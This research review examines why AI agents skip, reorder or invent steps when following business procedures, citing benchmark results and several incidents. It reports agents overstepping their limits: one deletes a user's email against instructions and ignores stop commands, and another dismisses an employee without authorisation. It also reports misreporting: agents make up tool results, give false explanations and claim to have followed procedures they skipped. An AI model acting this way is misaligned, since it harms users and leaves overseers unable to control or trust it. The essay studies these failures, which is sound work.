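Yagubyan advises developers to reduce ambiguity before they switch models, because vague wording had an effect of 0.74 on argument consistency and the choice of model had an effect of 0.08. These figures are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

The 0.74 is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. It can be larger than 1. The 0.08 is eta squared, the share of all the variance in the scores that goes with a particular grouping, and it can never be larger than 1. When there are two groups, and *p* is the share of cases in one of them, *d* converts approximately like this:

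```
eta squared = d² / (d² + 1 / (p × (1 - p)))
```

With four vague tasks out of 19, *p* is 0.21, and a *d* of 0.74 converts to a 0.08 share of the variance in arguments. Wording therefore accounted for about as much of the variance as the choice of model did. Only the wording effect was statistically significant, but an effect of a given size is easier to detect when comparing two groups than when comparing six.

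For tool sequences, which had the stronger link to correctness, the order reverses. The wording effect was a *d* of 0.58, which converts to about 0.05 on the scale used for the model effect, which was 0.15. By this measure, the choice of model mattered roughly three times as much as the wording.

The size of both effects depends on which models and tasks are tested. Meta's Llama 3.3 had a sequence similarity of 0.71 and the other five models had between 0.87 and 0.92, so most of the model effect came from including one weaker model. If half the tasks were vague and *d* stayed the same, the wording effect for arguments would rise to about 0.12. The test had few tasks, and its models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were old by late 2026.

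Yagubyan's advice is sensible because clarifying a vague request is still usually easier than changing models. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions more literally, did slightly better than GPT-4o on both measures. However, the margins of error overlap, so this is very weak support for the literalists.

### Different routes to the same question

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran a larger test with questions that nobody had made vague on purpose. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs. Each question required combining facts from different articles, and the agent had only three tools, to search for titles, open an article and submit an answer. Even so, the models averaged from 2.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 4.2 (Llama 3.1) different action sequences over ten runs of the same question.

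Mehta also ran a smaller trial, with 20 of the questions and five runs each, that changed the temperature but not the wording. At 0.7, Claude took an average of 1.7 different routes per question and Gemini 3 Pro took 2.2. At 0, both took the same route on every run of a question, while Llama's average fell from 3.3 to 2.3. Most of this variation therefore came from randomness in how the models choose tokens. Accuracy was the same at both settings, at 85 per cent for Claude and 75 per cent for Gemini.

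In the main test, agents were right more often on questions where they behaved consistently. Accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent, depending on the model, when an agent used one or two different sequences in ten runs, and 41 to 65 per cent when it used four or more. Hard questions explain part of this, since they can make an agent both search more widely and answer wrongly. When Mehta looked only at easy questions, Gemini's accuracy gap fell from 45 percentage points to 16.5, and Claude's disappeared. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, a link between consistency and accuracy remained for three of the four models, but it was weak for two of them.

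Yagubyan found that 60 per cent of first divergences between runs came in the first two steps, and suggested checking only those steps against a reference run. But Yagubyan's tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging three tool calls, so there were few later steps in which to diverge. In Mehta's test, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for Claude and GPT-5. Agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer little or no better than chance. An early check might still catch a bank's agent that changes an address before verifying the customer's identity, but it isn't a general test of whether a run will succeed.

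### Consistently wrong

On some questions, an agent took only one or two different routes across ten runs and usually got the answer wrong. This happened on 5.5 per cent of questions with Llama and 10 per cent with Claude, the most accurate and most consistent model. About 61 per cent of Claude's errors were of this kind, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's.

Some of these cases are marking mistakes. Mehta judged that about 30 per cent of the consistent errors on the hardest questions were right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real mistakes that an agent made repeatedly.

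Unclear wording can lead an agent to make the same mistake on every run. An agent that always misreads "the March invoice" the same way, for example, could get perfect scores for sequence and argument consistency. Measures of variation miss such mistakes, so they can underestimate the harm that unclear wording does.

The same problem limits what a user gains by running an agent several times. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by no more than two points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the models were then right on 87 to 88 per cent of the questions they answered, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but they answered only 54 to 62 per cent of all the questions. Gemini gained about one point. This method suits questions more than actions, since three runs of the invoice agent could send the customer three emails unless the developer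 held them back until the runs had agreed.

### Taking out the unclear tasks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service test, gives some more direct evidence about unclear instructions. It gave agents a written company policy and had them deal with a customer played by another model. Software then compared the final state of the company's database with the correct state.

The researchers rewrote the customers' instructions until they thought each had only one possible outcome. They examined 40 failed runs by GPT-4o on shop orders and attributed 36 to the agent and four to a typing error or ambiguity left in the customer's instructions. Unclear wording therefore caused at most a tenth of the failures in these edited tasks. It would probably cause more in ordinary requests, because few people test and rewrite a request before sending it.

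Better wording can't help much where an agent would do nearly as well without the text. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2 per cent of attempts with the company's policy in its prompt and 56.8 per cent without it. Yao and colleagues thought the model was mostly relying on common sense. On airline bookings, which have less intuitive rules about baggage and refunds, removing the policy cut the success rate from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent.

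Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and compared their results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks, but consistency between runs didn't reliably improve. This suggests that much of the inconsistency had causes other than faulty tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, though, because it also leaves out tasks with wrong answer keys, which change an agent's score but not its behaviour.

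Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction five times without changing its meaning. Success rates fell for many models, though the newest were modestly better. The same models performed well when tools failed or returned data in an unfamiliar format. Two wordings of an instruction can therefore both be clear to a person and still produce different results. Removing every ambiguity wouldn't remove this effect, and a writer can't detect it by rereading the text.

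### The chance of succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can reliably do a particular job. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A programmer who can test several versions of some code and keep the one that works may care about pass@k, but a bank whose customers get one attempt each will care more about pass^k.

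If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds on six of eight attempts at a task, its pass^2 is 15 divided by 28, or 54 per cent. Its pass^8 is zero, because two attempts failed.

GPT-4o passed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its score fell below 25 per cent at pass^8, which measures how often the agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer worded the same request differently from one attempt to the next. The drop therefore includes the agent's sensitivity to wording. Pass^k also normally depends only on results, so an agent can pass a τ-bench task even if it issues a refund without the confirmation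 that the policy requires.

A 60 per cent average is compatible with very different values of pass^8.

| How the agent performs | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 20% chance on the others | 60% | 50% | 92% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An agent whose failures are concentrated in certain tasks can be trusted with about half the work, once someone has identified which tasks it does reliably. If the failures are spread evenly across tasks, pass^8 is 0.6^8, or about 2%, and the agent can't be trusted with any of them.

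### Recent results

Newer models show both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, in areas such as shop orders, hotel bookings and insurance claims. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models complete 45 audit documents eight times each, and passed a document only if it met every item on a checklist.

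| Test | Model | Average | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had almost the same average on the business tasks, but Astra was far more likely to succeed every time. Astra's average was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its score over 20 attempts was more than twice as high, so someone choosing between those two by average would have picked the less dependable model. On the audit documents, Kimi K3 had a slightly higher average than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only Gemini had tasks on which it succeeded every time.

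The two tests calculate the last column differently. Li and colleagues raise each task's success rate to the power of 20, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts contributes 0.36. It would contribute zero under the τ-bench formula. Their simulated customers also word their replies differently from run to run, although the opening request stays the same.

Simple counts of tasks show the same contrast. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model had no tasks on which it succeeded every time, six on which it failed every time, and 19 with mixed results. Claude Opus succeeded every time on six, failed every time on eight, and had mixed results on 11. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had ten attempts at questions marked right or wrong, and its success rate was almost the same whether the measure required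 one success or ten. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 were much less consistent.

Concentrated failures are easier to deal with. With a few trial runs, a business can find most of the tasks that an agent like Astra can't do and give them to a person. Those tasks are also a good place to look for unclear wording, because an agent that fails the same task every time may be misreading the same phrase. A misreading can start when a request leaves something out. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), some models handled incomplete customer requests by settling on an early guess and continuing to search on that basis instead of asking.

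## Skipped, reordered and misread steps, and whether better models stop them

An agent that is good at every step of a procedure can still often get the whole procedure wrong. If it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
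|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

A small increase in accuracy per step, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, cuts failures on a 50-step procedure from about 40 runs in 100 to about five.

Real agents don't fit this arithmetic because their mistakes cluster. Suppose an agent completes nine runs in ten without a mistake, but misunderstands the task early in the tenth and gets five of its 50 steps wrong. It gets 99 per cent of steps right overall, and 90 per cent of its runs are perfect. Mistakes that cluster at one step can instead lower the success rate. If one confusing step fails half the time and the other 49 never fail, the agent again gets 99 per cent of steps right, but only half its runs succeed.

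Agents also notice some of their mistakes. An agent that repairs half of them has an effective success rate of 99.5 per cent per step, and 78 per cent of its 50-step runs end with nothing wrong. Noticing a mistake helps if the agent has only opened the wrong invoice, but not if it has already emailed it to the customer.

### Three tests of written procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents on 1,811 tasks from ten business procedures, such as registering a patient or deciding what to do about a flagged post. For each task, the agent received the written procedure, the details of one case and a set of simulated tools. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One simply called tools and succeeded on 27 per cent of tasks. The other used ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each tool call, and succeeded on 48 per cent.

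The procedure for flagged posts required four tools in a strict order. The simpler agent called all four in only 66.9 per cent of tasks. On this procedure, 79.3 per cent of its tool calls failed, mostly because it had supplied the wrong inputs. When a call failed, the agent sometimes skipped that step or estimated the result. In several runs it made results up, such as a number between 0 and 100 for a user's "trust score".

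Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) later expanded *SOP-Bench* to 2,411 tasks and tested 11 models. Claude 4 Opus did best, succeeding on 72.4 per cent of tasks with ReAct, compared with 48 per cent in the original test. Most of that improvement must have come from changes to the tasks and to the software around the model, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the original test, now scored 65.4 per cent with ReAct and 65.8 per cent with the simpler design.

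Newer models did no better than slightly older ones in the revised test. With ReAct, Sonnet's score fell from 68.7 per cent for Claude 4 to 63.3 per cent for Claude 4.5, and Opus's fell from 72.4 to 68.3 per cent between the same generations. With the simpler design, the two generations scored almost the same. These differences are small compared with the variation between procedures, so they are weak evidence that the newer models were worse, but they suggest that a business shouldn't assume an upgrade will help. On the customer service procedure, the best result came from Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024.

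SOP-Bench marks only the final answer. An agent that registered a patient correctly without checking the insurance would pass.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 23 standard operating procedures (SOPs) from the records of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that was already using language models for them. The models had no tools. They read an SOP, usually followed by a conversation with a customer, and had to choose the right response or decision. The average SOP was about 5,000 tokens long. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2.

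The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning turned on, scored 46 out of 100. Credit for formatting inflated that score, and the model answered only a third of the tasks correctly (132 of 397). But Wang and colleagues chose cases that had been giving the company trouble, so the score doesn't show how often a model would fail in everyday work.

They found three main types of error and counted them for the top three models. The most common was what they call route blindness, in which the model takes the wrong branch or jumps to a step out of sequence. DeepSeek made this error in 177 answers, misunderstood the conversation in 166 and miscalculated in 60, with some answers containing more than one error. Many of the misunderstandings would be easy for a person to avoid. In one conversation, a customer threatened to complain but then let the matter go, and models still treated it as a complaint.

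The models did much better on procedures with long chains of steps than on those with few levels but many options. DeepSeek scored 64 on the long chains and 32 on the procedures with many options, which averaged 58 possible endpoints. If compounding errors were the main problem, the long chains should have been harder.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, tested how well models follow the long prompts that developers write for agents. They collected prompts from 50 real agents and combined them with user requests to make 707 instructions, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements on format, content and tool use. The best model met every requirement in 27.2 per cent of the instructions, and no model met more than 59.8 per cent of the requirements overall.

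These two figures are good evidence that mistakes cluster. A model with a 59.8 per cent chance of meeting each of 12 independent requirements would follow the whole instruction about 0.2 per cent of the time. The model with that score, o1-mini, followed the whole instruction 26.9 per cent of the time. Some instructions had fewer than 12 requirements, which explains part of the gap, but the failures must also have been concentrated in particular instructions.

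| Test | Best result | Newest models tested | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP-Bench, revised | 72% of tasks | Claude 4.5 | The final answer |
| SOP-Maze | 33% of tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | The chosen response or decision |
| AgentIF | 27% of instructions followed perfectly | Qwen3 | Each requirement, in a single reply |

All the models in the table date from 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of what a leading model could do in December 2026. Wang and colleagues published a new version of SOP-Maze in July 2026 that divides the same 397 tasks into 3,422 subtasks. They still concluded that nearly all leading models struggled with it.

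### From 500 instructions to 5,000

The clearest progress has been on tests that count how many instructions a model can follow at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. Even the best model included only 68 per cent of the words when given all 500. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, the models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones, but with the longest lists the errors were spread evenly. Kutomanov (2026) reviews this and similar research in *Instruction Capacity*.

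Leading models can now pass this test. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated it in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models performed about as before, but the newer ones included all 500 words. Arize had to extend the list to thousands of words before the newer models failed.

| Model | Result | How it failed |
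|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began leaving words out at about 750 | Left out nearly half of 2,000 words |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of 5,000 words | Left words out, or refused because a safety filter objected to some combination of them |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000 words | Used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% of 5,000 words, with one dip at 4,000 | Stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical |

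Some of these failures are arguably better than the old ones. A developer who gets a refusal knows something has gone wrong, but may not notice that a report that looks finished is missing 150 words.

However, including a word is a very simple instruction. It applies in every case, the model can do it at any point in the report, and it doesn't depend on the other words. Procedures, by contrast, have conditions and an order. Arize accepts that the result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file, but its advice that developers can now write very long files more or less assumes that they do. Another 2026 study, Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, looks at requirements that an answer must satisfy jointly, and its title is much less optimistic.

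*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with up to ten instructions at a time and found that performance fell steadily as the number rose. Scores also depend heavily on the method of marking. According to Kutomanov, a language model judge gave a score of 0.657 for ten instructions, while a program that checked them gave 0.213. AgentIF used GPT-4o to judge many of its requirements, so its scores, though low, may still be too high.

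### Long prompts and wrongly checked conditions

Models may miss steps because a prompt is long or because it contains many requirements. In AgentIF, hardly any model followed an instruction of more than 6,000 words perfectly, but longer instructions usually contain more requirements, so this doesn't show that length itself is the problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when they received them one at a time, but neglected some when they received many together.

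Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. For one SOP-Maze procedure, they kept the full text but asked the model to apply only the rule it had been getting wrong. Accuracy rose sharply, and removing the rest of the text made little further difference, so the main difficulty was having to apply many rules together. Length does seem to matter for another procedure, which required calculating reply times. Claude Opus 4 was right 40 per cent of the time on the original task, improved by over 20 points when the question was simpler, and reached 90 per cent only when the SOP was removed completely.

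Unnecessary tools can have a similar effect to unnecessary text. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a video annotation procedure with either the six tools it needed or those six plus 20 others. It succeeded on 37 per cent of tasks with six tools and 20.8 per cent with 26.

Agents skip many steps because they check a condition wrongly. Suppose the invoice procedure tells the agent to ask the manager for approval if the customer is new. An agent that misreads the customer's record and decides the customer is an existing one will skip the approval and go straight to the email. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the reasoning that models wrote before answering. The models often moved on too early because they decided that they had already met the conditions for a later step.

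Qi and colleagues measured how often models fail to meet a conditional requirement because they check the condition wrongly. They took the conditional requirements that four models had failed to meet and removed the conditions, so that "if the customer is new, ask for approval" would become "ask for approval". If the model then complied, they counted the original failure as a wrongly checked condition. More than 30 per cent of the failures fell into this group. In the rest, the model didn't comply even without the condition, so better judgement about conditions would have fixed only a minority of the failures.

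There is less evidence about steps done in the wrong order. SOP-Maze groups them with wrong branches and skipped steps under "route blindness", and neither SOP-Bench nor AgentIF counts them separately.

### Instructions that conflict or overlap

An SOP may contain two rules that apply to the same case. In SOP-Maze, one rule gives Step 9 priority over Step 3 when a customer's question involves both. Models often followed Step 3 anyway because it was the more general rule. About a quarter of the instructions in AgentIF contain a rule about other rules, such as which of several to follow, and models did worst when they had to make that selection. Qi and colleagues suggest that the instruction to select one rule may seem to contradict the others, though they didn't test this.

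Some procedures include overlapping steps without saying why. The patient registration procedure at the University of North Texas Health Science Center requires staff to verify all insurance before the appointment, and in a later step to verify insurance information before check-in. It doesn't explain how to do either check or why both are necessary. An experienced receptionist probably knows that insurance can lapse between booking and arrival, but an agent might reasonably treat the second check as a duplicate and skip it. *One Step at a Time* (2026) proposes that agents fail SOP-Bench tasks mainly because the instructions aren't specific enough, and much less because the procedures are complex.

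Later messages can also replace earlier instructions. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which models read a series of updates to a set of values and then had to give the latest value of each. The models became less accurate as the number of out-of-date values grew, even when the text stayed the same length. An agent could similarly act on an approval limit that the manager has since changed.

### Instructions that disappear

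Models follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation continues. In a test with 50-turn conversations, which Kutomanov also describes, compliance fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11 per cent when there was a single requirement and by more than 38 per cent when there were several. In another test, with older models and up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. The models could evidently follow many of the requirements they had missed, but weren't picking them out of the earlier text.

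During a long task, an instruction may drop out of the text the model sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record of the task gets too long, the program running the model often replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model can't follow it, however capable the model is.

This may be what happened to Yue, a researcher at Meta, who let an OpenClaw agent sort her email in early 2026. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't take action until I tell you to" (Huang, 2026, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*). The agent began deleting large numbers of messages. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction.

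Yue's instruction was clear, so neither ambiguity nor literal reading explains the deletions. The agent skipped the required step of waiting for her approval. If Huang's account is right, the software that managed the agent's memory failed, and the model may have followed the remaining text exactly.

Huang doesn't explain how anyone established that the instruction was missing, and an essay written months later is weaker evidence than a record of the text the model received. The missing instruction also can't explain why the later commands to stop had no effect, because those commands were explicit. They may not have reached the model while it was working through a batch of deletions, or the model may have received them and carried on. A developer would need to know which happened, because better training could help only if the model received the commands.

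### Rewards for the right answer

Training may also encourage agents to skip steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. If a bank's agent is trained on changes of address and rewarded whenever the database ends up with the correct new address, a run that skips the identity check earns the same reward as one that includes it. If training also favours shorter runs, skipping the check earns a higher reward.

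The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Qi and colleagues found that models that reason before answering left out required tools more often than other models did, and they suggest that these models may rely more on what they already know. One would expect this of models trained mainly to reach correct answers, but the finding comes from only 50 tool errors per model, and the models are old. Kutomanov describes a more direct experiment, in which training Llama 4 Maverick with a reward for meeting every item on a checklist raised its score for following complex instructions by 6.7 points. This shows that rewarding the requirements helps, but not how much of the original problem came from rewarding only the answer.

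### Seventy-two eggs

Sometimes an agent adds a step. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list in November 2026. The list had no eggs on it, but the agent put four cartons of 18 in the online basket, and Smith received all 72 eggs.

When Smith asked why, the agent said it had no good answer and could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs. Smith pointed out that there was no such line, and the agent concluded that it had added them "without any reason".

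Either the agent misread another item as eggs, or it added eggs that weren't on the list. Adding an item is a different error from skipping or reordering a step or following one too literally. A better-worded list would hardly have helped, since people don't normally write down what not to buy.

The cause is unknown. Smith called the mistake a hallucination, a common term for content that a model makes up, but the term doesn't explain why it happened. The agent might have misread the photo, used a record of an earlier order, or found the eggs already in the basket. Its own explanations are poor evidence, because a model asked why it did something may write a plausible reason. The agent gave a plainly false reason and changed it as soon as Smith objected. The record of tool calls and the text the model had at the time could narrow down the cause, but Landymore's account relies on a screenshot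 of the conversation.

According to the agent's message, Smith had checked out the basket himself, so he had a chance to catch the mistake before paying but missed it. An extra item is easy to overlook when all the other items are correct.

### Finishing a task and following its steps

People who expect better models to solve the problem can cite the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the estimate was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

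An agent doing 27 hours' worth of work probably takes hundreds of actions. If it had a 99 per cent chance of getting each action right and never corrected a mistake, it would get through 500 actions successfully in fewer than one in a hundred runs. To finish work this long, the leading models must be making far fewer mistakes than that or correcting many of them, and most likely both.

But finishing a task doesn't show that the agent followed the procedure it was given. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a missing step often causes a visible problem. If an agent forgets to update part of a program, a test fails and the agent can look for the cause. A bank's agent that forgets the identity check gets no such warning, so getting better at recovering from errors will help much less with a step like that.

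A more capable agent may see less need for some steps. If it can tell from an invoice that the total is almost certainly right, opening the order will seem like wasted effort, and skipping that step usually won't change the answer. The business may still want the order opened every time because it has to show an auditor that somebody checked.

Better models have largely stopped leaving items out of long lists, and they will probably keep getting better at checking conditions and understanding conversations. It is much less certain that they also skip fewer of the steps that don't affect the answer. One useful measure is the share of tasks in which the agent called every required tool. The first SOP-Bench paper reports this as 66.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on flagged posts. The revised paper, which covers 11 models, reports only how many tasks the agents completed and how many answers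 they got right.

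## What clearer wording and enforced order each repair

A business whose agent keeps skipping a check can rewrite the procedure, or it can stop the agent from choosing the order of steps. In *One Step at a Time*, Hans Schabert of Amazon Web Services and Christoph Peters of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich tried both remedies in the summer of 2026 on 13 of the business procedures in SOP-Bench. They tested four open models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, the most capable. The main experiment had 15,475 trials.

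### Rewriting the text

In a separate study, DeepSeek attempted the tasks with several versions of each procedure. It got 61 per cent right with the original text and 83 per cent with a rewritten version.

The rewritten version that worked named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave the thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. For example, "calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction to call a particular tool. The version also used capitalised keywords from internet standards, in which MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option, but adding only the keywords had made almost no difference in early trials. Adding information about the tools to the original text gained less than a point.

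bsuh's argument that anyone who resorts to writing "MANDATORY" has reached the limit of prompting is therefore half right. Capital letters do little for a vague step, but DeepSeek gained 22 points from text that gave it more information.

The gain could be smaller on a new procedure, because Schabert and Peters corrected the rewritten text in four domains after pilot runs on the same tasks they used for the final measurements. They also didn't test the tool names, thresholds and unusual cases separately, so a writer can't tell which to add first.

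Clearer text also made it easier for the agent to skip the work. With the original text, 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek's correct answers came from runs in which it hadn't followed the procedure, compared with 5.1 per cent with the rewritten text. For example, an invoice procedure might tell the agent to look up the customer's risk score and ask for approval if the score is high. If the writer adds that customers with unpaid invoices always score high, an agent that can see an unpaid invoice can get the answer right without the lookup.

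One extra sentence can be enough to stop a strong model from repeating finished work. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had agents carry out simulated projects in which the user sometimes mentioned a step that the agent had already finished. Many agents repeated the step. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 16 of 32 projects without a mistake, and all 32 when the instructions added a sentence telling it to perform each step only once. Without reasoning, the same sentence raised its total only from 4 to 11.

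Clarification can also fail. In *SLBench* (2026), a test of how agents follow the logic of their skills, clearer text reduced violations from 11 of 12 cases to five. Of the other seven, only two became clearly safe and five were inconclusive. In one of the remaining violations, the agent still edited production files before validating the change in a test environment. In another, it declared a hand-off complete before the reviewer had approved it.

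### One step at a time

The main experiment compared two ways of giving the agent the rewritten procedure. In one, the agent received the whole text in its prompt. In the other, a server sent one step at a time and waited for a structured record of what the agent had done before sending the next.

This is weaker than the sandwich program, in which the code performs the actions itself. Here the model still makes every tool call, and the server moves on when the model reports that it has finished. The server fully controls the order in which the agent reads the steps, but only indirectly controls what the agent does.

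The table shows the results for 12 of the procedures, with the whole text first and one step at a time second.

| Model | Followed the procedure | Right without following it | Right and followed it | Change in all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
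| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

All four models followed the procedure more often, and right answers that skipped it almost disappeared. For Ministral, the share of answers that were right and followed the procedure also rose by 6.5 percentage points. But about two-thirds of that gain came from replacing shortcuts with answers that followed the procedure, and the rise in its total number of right answers could be due to chance.

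The three larger models gave fewer right answers overall. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the removal of shortcuts. That explanation fits DeepSeek well but GLM less well, because GLM lost more right answers that had followed the procedure than ones reached by shortcuts.

The agents improved most where they had previously ignored the procedure. On a procedure for detecting faked web traffic, accuracy backed by the process rose by an average of 40 points. It fell on two procedures with many branches, by 22 points on video classification and by 14 on one of the two for detecting referral abuse. An agent that can't look ahead may not know what a later branch will need. For example, step 2 might ask for the invoice total and step 6 might need the total before tax. An agent that had read the whole procedure could have noted both at step 2.

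Giving the agent one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as giving it the whole text, because it had to process the conversation so far again at every step. Storing the repeated text would reduce the cost. With this method, Ministral cost 1.0 cent a task and Kimi cost 4.4 cents. A business would more naturally compare Ministral's result with that of Kimi reading the whole text, which cost 2.1 cents and was much more accurate.

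### Right answers without the checks

Skipped work was clearest in a procedure for vetting business customers. When the models were given the whole text at once, between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs that hadn't followed the procedure. When they were given one step at a time, this fell to 8 per cent for Ministral and zero for the others.

However, DeepSeek also got fewer of these 90 tasks right, 35 instead of 73. It had used shortcuts to reach 36 of the 73, and hardly any of those became correct answers that followed the procedure. A bank that must show it carried out the checks would have to prefer the result with 35 correct answers, but would also want to know why the checks so often led to a wrong answer.

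In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for hidden failures in runs by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 that *τ-bench*, the customer service test, had marked as successful. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, and found violations in between 27 and 78 per cent of them. These included faults such as misdescribing the company's policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered, so the figures don't measure skipped steps alone.

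An agent can also perform a check and ignore the result. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test that uses long workplace policies, a company required written authorisation from one of two named people before dismissing an employee. A vice-president who was not one of the two ordered an immediate dismissal. In one run, the model searched for the authorisation, found none, and went ahead with the dismissal anyway.

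To prevent this, the company needed software that made the dismissal depend on what the search found. Requiring the search to come first wouldn't have helped, because the agent did search first.

### What counted as following the procedure

Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. They didn't check the inputs or whether the agent used the results. If a bank's procedure expected two tools, one to check the customer's identity and one to change the address, an agent that only changed the address could pass this test.

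The standard for adherence was deliberately loose because many procedures allow several valid routes. When it required every expected tool, adherence fell for two models under one-step delivery, from 87 to 84 per cent for GLM and from 89 to 83 per cent for Kimi.

The stricter result isn't reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task needs. For some branching procedures, the researchers had to infer the list from successful runs with the whole text, which favours that method, just as using successful one-step runs would favour the other. The study is therefore good evidence that agents stopped abandoning whole procedures, but it can't show whether the more capable models skipped fewer individual steps.

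The experiment also changed several things at once. One-step delivery hid the later steps, gave the agent less text to read at a time and added instructions about how to handle each step. Some of the benefit may come from the shorter text, and an agent can be given shorter text without a server controlling the order.

The method also did not make every run the same. Among runs that followed the procedure, the share taking the most common route rose from 65 to 78 per cent for DeepSeek and from 74 to 79 per cent for Kimi, though Kimi's increase could be chance. Some of the remaining variation is legitimate, because different cases need different branches.

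Another weakness is that the server relies on the agent's own reports. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a request to a patient's insurer without opening the laboratory results, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

### Checking each action against the manual

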